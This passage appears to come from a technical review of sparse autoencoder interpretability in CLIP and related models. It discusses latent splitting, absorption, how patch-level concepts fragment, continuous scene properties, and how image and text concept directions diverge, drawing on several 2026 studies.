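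Runs with different seeds also use the same training images. If nearly every husky in ImageNet stands in snow, each run may learn the same husky-in-snow latent. Retraining the SAE on a different collection, preferably one with huskies in many settings, would be a stricter test.

### When one snow latent becomes several

A wider dictionary can replace a general latent with several narrower ones. Researchers call this splitting. One snow latent might become separate latents for powder, snowy branches, ski slopes and snowy roofs. If the four kinds are equally common and each activates only its own latent, each latent has 25% recall for snow in general.

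Splitting a snow latent by kind of snow is fairly harmless, because each resulting latent can still keep its meaning when the object changes, and adding up their activations could recover a general snow detector. Splitting by object would be worse, as it would produce one latent for snow around dogs and another for snow around vehicles. In the crossed test, latents for different kinds of snow would depend little on the object, while latents for snow around particular objects would have a large interaction share. The test would need several snowy backgrounds, since a single one might activate only one of the latents for different kinds of snow.

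The published examples of splitting in CLIP concern objects. Choi and colleagues found a ConSDL latent for golden retrievers in a dictionary of 3,072 latents. In a dictionary of 12,288, six latents had similar directions and represented features such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. But in the L1 and TopK dictionaries, the retriever latent was almost identical at both widths, with similarities of 0.99 and 0.98, so a wider dictionary doesn't always split a concept. The number of active latents also changed, from about 32 to 128, so width may not be the only cause of the splitting in ConSDL.

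A family of similar latents may persist between runs even when its individual members change. Choi and colleagues grouped similar directions into clusters and checked whether the same clusters appeared with other seeds. A score of 1 meant that the clusters agreed as much across seeds as they did when the clustering was repeated on a single dictionary. ConSDL scored 1 for clusters of about 192 latents, 0.94 for clusters of 12 and 0.88 for clusters of three. If scenes behave similarly, a family of snow latents could be more reliable to study than any one of its members.

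### When a husky latent absorbs the snow

After a concept splits, the general latent can remain but miss some of the cases it should cover. This happens in absorption, where a more specific latent also represents the general property, and the general latent stays inactive whenever the specific one is active.

In the toy case of the husky in snow, the L1 penalty favoured one combined latent over separate snow and husky latents. If the husky latent's direction shifts to the combined one, (0.89, 0.45), the snow latent can stay at zero for huskies in snow. It is still needed for other snowy pictures, so it keeps its direction. Its activations with four objects would be:

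| Setting | Husky | Bus | Mailbox | Cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, without absorption | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Snow, with absorption | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lawn, in either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absorption reduces the background's share of the variance in the latent's activation from 100% to 60%, with the object and its interaction with the background accounting for 20% each. The latent still responds only to snow, but it is no longer object-invariant.

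A snow latent affected by absorption would appear object-invariant in its top-activating images while missing most snowy pictures. Suppose that 95% of the snowy pictures in a collection show huskies. Without absorption, nearly all the top images would show huskies. With absorption, the latent would miss that 95%, and its top 16 images would show buses, mailboxes, cows and empty fields, all in snow. The crossed test would reveal the problem only if it included the objects that usually appear in the setting, in this case huskies.

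Absorption would also distort ablation results. If a husky latent had absorbed snow, turning off the snow latent would not affect a picture of a husky in snow, so one might conclude that CLIP ignores snow when it recognises huskies. Similarly, if a duck latent had absorbed water, removing the water latent in Waterbirds would help CLIP with landbirds on water but change nothing for ducks on water, even if CLIP relied heavily on the water in those images.

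An image vector that has a large dot product with a latent's direction but doesn't activate that latent is a possible case of absorption. In the toy case, the vector for a husky in snow has a dot product of 2 with the snow direction, while the snow latent's activation is 0. This pattern can also arise because another latent's direction happens to point partly towards snow. Computing activations more accurately would not be enough to prevent absorption. ConSDL's search also uses an L1 penalty, so if the dictionary contained the shifted husky latent, the search would still prefer it to separate husky and snow latents. None of the CLIP studies above measured absorption, so the example shows only that it could happen.

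### Why patches of the same snowfield get different latents

A scene concept can also split across patches in SAEs trained on patch tokens. Suppose four neighbouring patches in a row show snow. One dictionary has a snow latent that activates at 2 on all four. Another has latent A activating at 2 on the first and third patches, and latent B activating at 2 on the second and fourth. If both dictionaries reconstruct the patches equally well, their standard loss is the same, because it adds up the error and sparsity penalty of each patch. Shuffling the patches would not change the loss either.

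In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs in effect assume that the concepts in each patch are independent of those in other patches. Real images violate this assumption because snow, grass and ceilings extend over many patches. In DINOv2, they found that a patch's neighbours predict its vector better than the same number of random patches from the same image. The SAE's loss ignores this relationship between neighbours, so it doesn't favour using one latent for a whole snowfield.

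Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits the activations of patch i into a smooth part s_i and a local part r_i. It adds a penalty to the loss that includes the term

Σ w_ij ‖s_i − s_j‖²

where the sum runs over neighbouring patches and w_ij is the weight of each pair. With weights of 1 and all the activations in the smooth part, this term is 0 for the single snow latent. For latents A and B, it is 8 for each of the three neighbouring pairs, or 24 in total. The encoder predicts the smooth part from the patch's neighbours without using the patch itself. A second encoder then explains what remains, such as edges and small objects, and another term in the loss encourages the local parts of neighbouring patches to differ.

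Mencattini and colleagues compared this with standard SAEs on DINOv2 ViT-B/14, using ADE20K's labelled scenes. For each class, they found the latent that detected it best and divided its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by that of a linear classifier. With TopK sparsity, this ratio averaged 57.5% for standard SAEs and 65.4% for the new method. They also measured how much more similar activations are within a region than across its borders, and this score rose from 15.5 to 25.9. Both measures also improved with the other three kinds of sparsity. A language model that was not told which method had produced each latent rated the new latents as more coherent.

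The drawback was less accurate reconstruction, especially of fine detail. The standard SAE's R² was 0.37 higher at the finest scale and 0.11 higher at the coarsest. This might be acceptable for a snow latent, but the lost detail could include the texture that distinguishes snow from a white sheet.

Spatial-SAE is promising for backgrounds because its examples include complete maps for grass and ceilings. But the averages combine backgrounds with objects, and the team tested DINOv2, not CLIP. A smoother map is also not evidence of object invariance, because Spatial-SAE could smooth the map of an Elsewhere latent and make the latent look even more like one for grass.

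Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, tackled the same problem in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a chat model rather than CLIP. Their SAEs cover both image and text tokens. In one example, a standard SAE's latent for a park bench was also active on the grass. Their structured SAE first groups patches into regions based on how close they are and how much they attend to each other. During training, one penalty encourages different regions to use different latents, and another encourages each latent to cover its whole region.

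At layer 15, the average overlap between a region and its best-fitting latent rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Some increase was likely, because the training rewards latents that cover whole regions. The method could in principle discourage husky-in-snow latents, since the husky and the snow would usually be in different regions. But a latent active only on the snow can still depend on the husky through attention.

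In the standard SAE at that layer, the monosemanticity score was 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. Liao and colleagues conclude that single-meaning latents are harder to learn for vision than for text. Part of the gap may come from the score's baseline, which can differ between images and text. With CLIP as the external encoder, even raw neurons scored 0.48 on images. The 0.492 score is therefore weak evidence about whether a vision latent has one meaning, and no evidence about scene latents in CLIP.

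### Time of day, fog and other continuous properties

Some scene properties may have no single latent because they vary continuously, as when daylight fades into night, whereas snow is roughly either present or absent. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how SAEs represent continuous properties in the language model Llama-3.1-8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. The model's vectors for years, temperatures, colours and days of the week lie on curves or curved surfaces (manifolds) instead of along single directions.

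An SAE can represent such a curve in two ways. A small, fixed group of latents can span the space that contains the whole curve, with activations that change smoothly along it. Or many latents can cover the curve, each responding to a short stretch. In Llama, the SAEs did something in between, with many overlapping latents. For calendar years, some latents were active for a particular final digit, while others carried information about the decade.

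Time of day might work similarly in CLIP. Suppose it forms a circle in two dimensions, with noon at (1, 0), dusk at (0, 1), midnight at (−1, 0) and dawn at (0, −1). Activations can't be negative, so a natural dictionary would have four latents with these directions and none for time of day as a whole. A picture taken halfway between noon and dusk is at (0.71, 0.71) and activates the noon and dusk latents equally. The midnight latent's activation grows gradually from 0 at dusk to 1 at midnight, even though it looks like a night latent.

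Training with another seed could rotate all four directions by 45 degrees, giving latents for afternoon, late evening, early morning and mid-morning. This dictionary also reconstructs every point on the circle exactly, and its average L1 penalty is the same if the pictures are spread evenly over the day. Yet the similarity between matched directions is only 0.71. An unstable latent is therefore weak evidence for a unit in CLIP, but CLIP may still represent the property. One could check this by testing whether the groups of latents span the same plane in both dictionaries. Real photographs are mostly taken in daylight, which might make some choices of direction more likely than others.

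A single latent could represent fog density through its activation if thicker fog only moves CLIP's vector further along one direction. But the direction may change as the fog thickens, because light haze mainly softens distant hills while thick fog hides them. The SAE might then have separate latents for haze, mist and dense fog, and the haze latent could be inactive in the densest fog. Plotting each latent's activation against fog density, with the scene and object held constant, would distinguish these cases.

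Comparing directions is not enough to find the members of such a family. Bhalla and colleagues found that cosine similarity failed to group the latents for colours, days and temperatures correctly, and that statistics on which latents were active together worked better. Their preferred model also accounts for latents that strongly tend not to be active together, as one would expect of those for noon and midnight. It removes indirect correlations between latents, but a husky latent and a snow latent might still end up in the same group if huskies and snow usually appear together in the training pictures.

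All of this evidence comes from synthetic data and a language model, so applying it to time of day and fog in CLIP is an inference. If that inference is right, a search for a single neuron for night could fail even though CLIP represents night well.

### Different directions for the picture and the word

A stable visual snow latent might also not match the word "snow", because CLIP's training does not force a concept to have the same direction in images and text. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained separate SAEs on the image and text embeddings of CLIP and three similar models. They then looked for image and text latents that were active on the same image-caption pairs.

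For pairs of latents with a correlation of at least 0.6, they measured how similar the directions were:

| Latents compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Image latents from two seeds | 0.83 |
| Text latents from two seeds | 0.83 |
| Image latent and text latent | 0.44 |

The high agreement between seeds is consistent with the lower figures from Choi and colleagues, because this comparison includes only latents that already respond alike. Unstable latents explain some of the gap between images and text. When Lee and colleagues kept only pairs in which both latents were among the most stable 5%, the similarity rose to about 0.7. They also compared the image latent and the text latent that best identified each of 65 object categories in COCO, and found an average similarity of 0.49. They did not test scene categories.

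This is a problem for naming a latent by its nearest text embedding. Suppose the image and text directions for snow have a similarity of 0.44, and the word's embedding contains only the text direction. A perfect visual snow latent would then barely exceed the 0.42 threshold that Zaigrajew and colleagues used for a valid name, and it would fail their second condition if "winter" had a similarity of 0.23. Separate image and text directions may therefore be one reason so few of their latents had a valid name.

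The word nearest to a latent could be the wrong name for it. The argument by Peng and colleagues implies that the image vector for snow points partly towards the text vector for "husky". If so, the word closest to a latent that really represents snow might be "husky". One would have to check the name against pictures of snow without huskies.

Training one SAE on images and text together does not necessarily solve this. Lee and colleagues prove that, for a simplified SAE with enough latents and very sparse concepts, separate latents give lower reconstruction error when a concept's image and text directions differ. A single latent halfway between them loses a share (1 − ρ)/2 of the concept's squared length, where ρ is the cosine similarity of the directions. At ρ = 0.44, this is 28%.

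One recommendation is to train separate SAEs for images and text, then pair their latents by their activations on image-caption pairs. This paired the right latents for 29 of the 65 object categories, compared with 16 for a shared SAE. Scenes could be harder to pair because captions may leave out the background. If captions mention huskies more often than the snow around them, a visual snow latent could be paired with the text latent for huskies.

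Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*. They trained a shared SAE with a small extra reward for using the same latents on an image and its caption. In six models, including two sizes of CLIP, they found the latents active on both images and text account for the whole match between image and text embeddings. Latents active on only images or only text explain why the two kinds of embeddings occupy separate regions, and removing those latents did not harm performance.

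The two teams disagree about the extent to which images and text really share directions. On synthetic data where the image and text directions were identical, the ordinary shared SAE often failed to find the common latents, and the version with the reward did much better. Lee and colleagues' separate directions could therefore be partly a result of how they trained their SAEs. But Lee and colleagues also show that a strong enough reward of this kind merges directions that really are different. The reward that Dhimoïla and colleagues used was very small, but it still lowered the reconstruction's R² from 0.86 to 0.84 for the smaller CLIP model.

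A snow latent active on both pictures and captions would be the easiest to name, though it could still be a conjunction unit. A latent active only on pictures might represent film grain, a blurred backdrop or a kind of light that captions rarely name. It could be monosemantic and object-invariant and still have almost no effect on zero-shot classification, which depends only on how the image embedding compares with text. Running an image similarity search with and without the latent would better show what it contributes.
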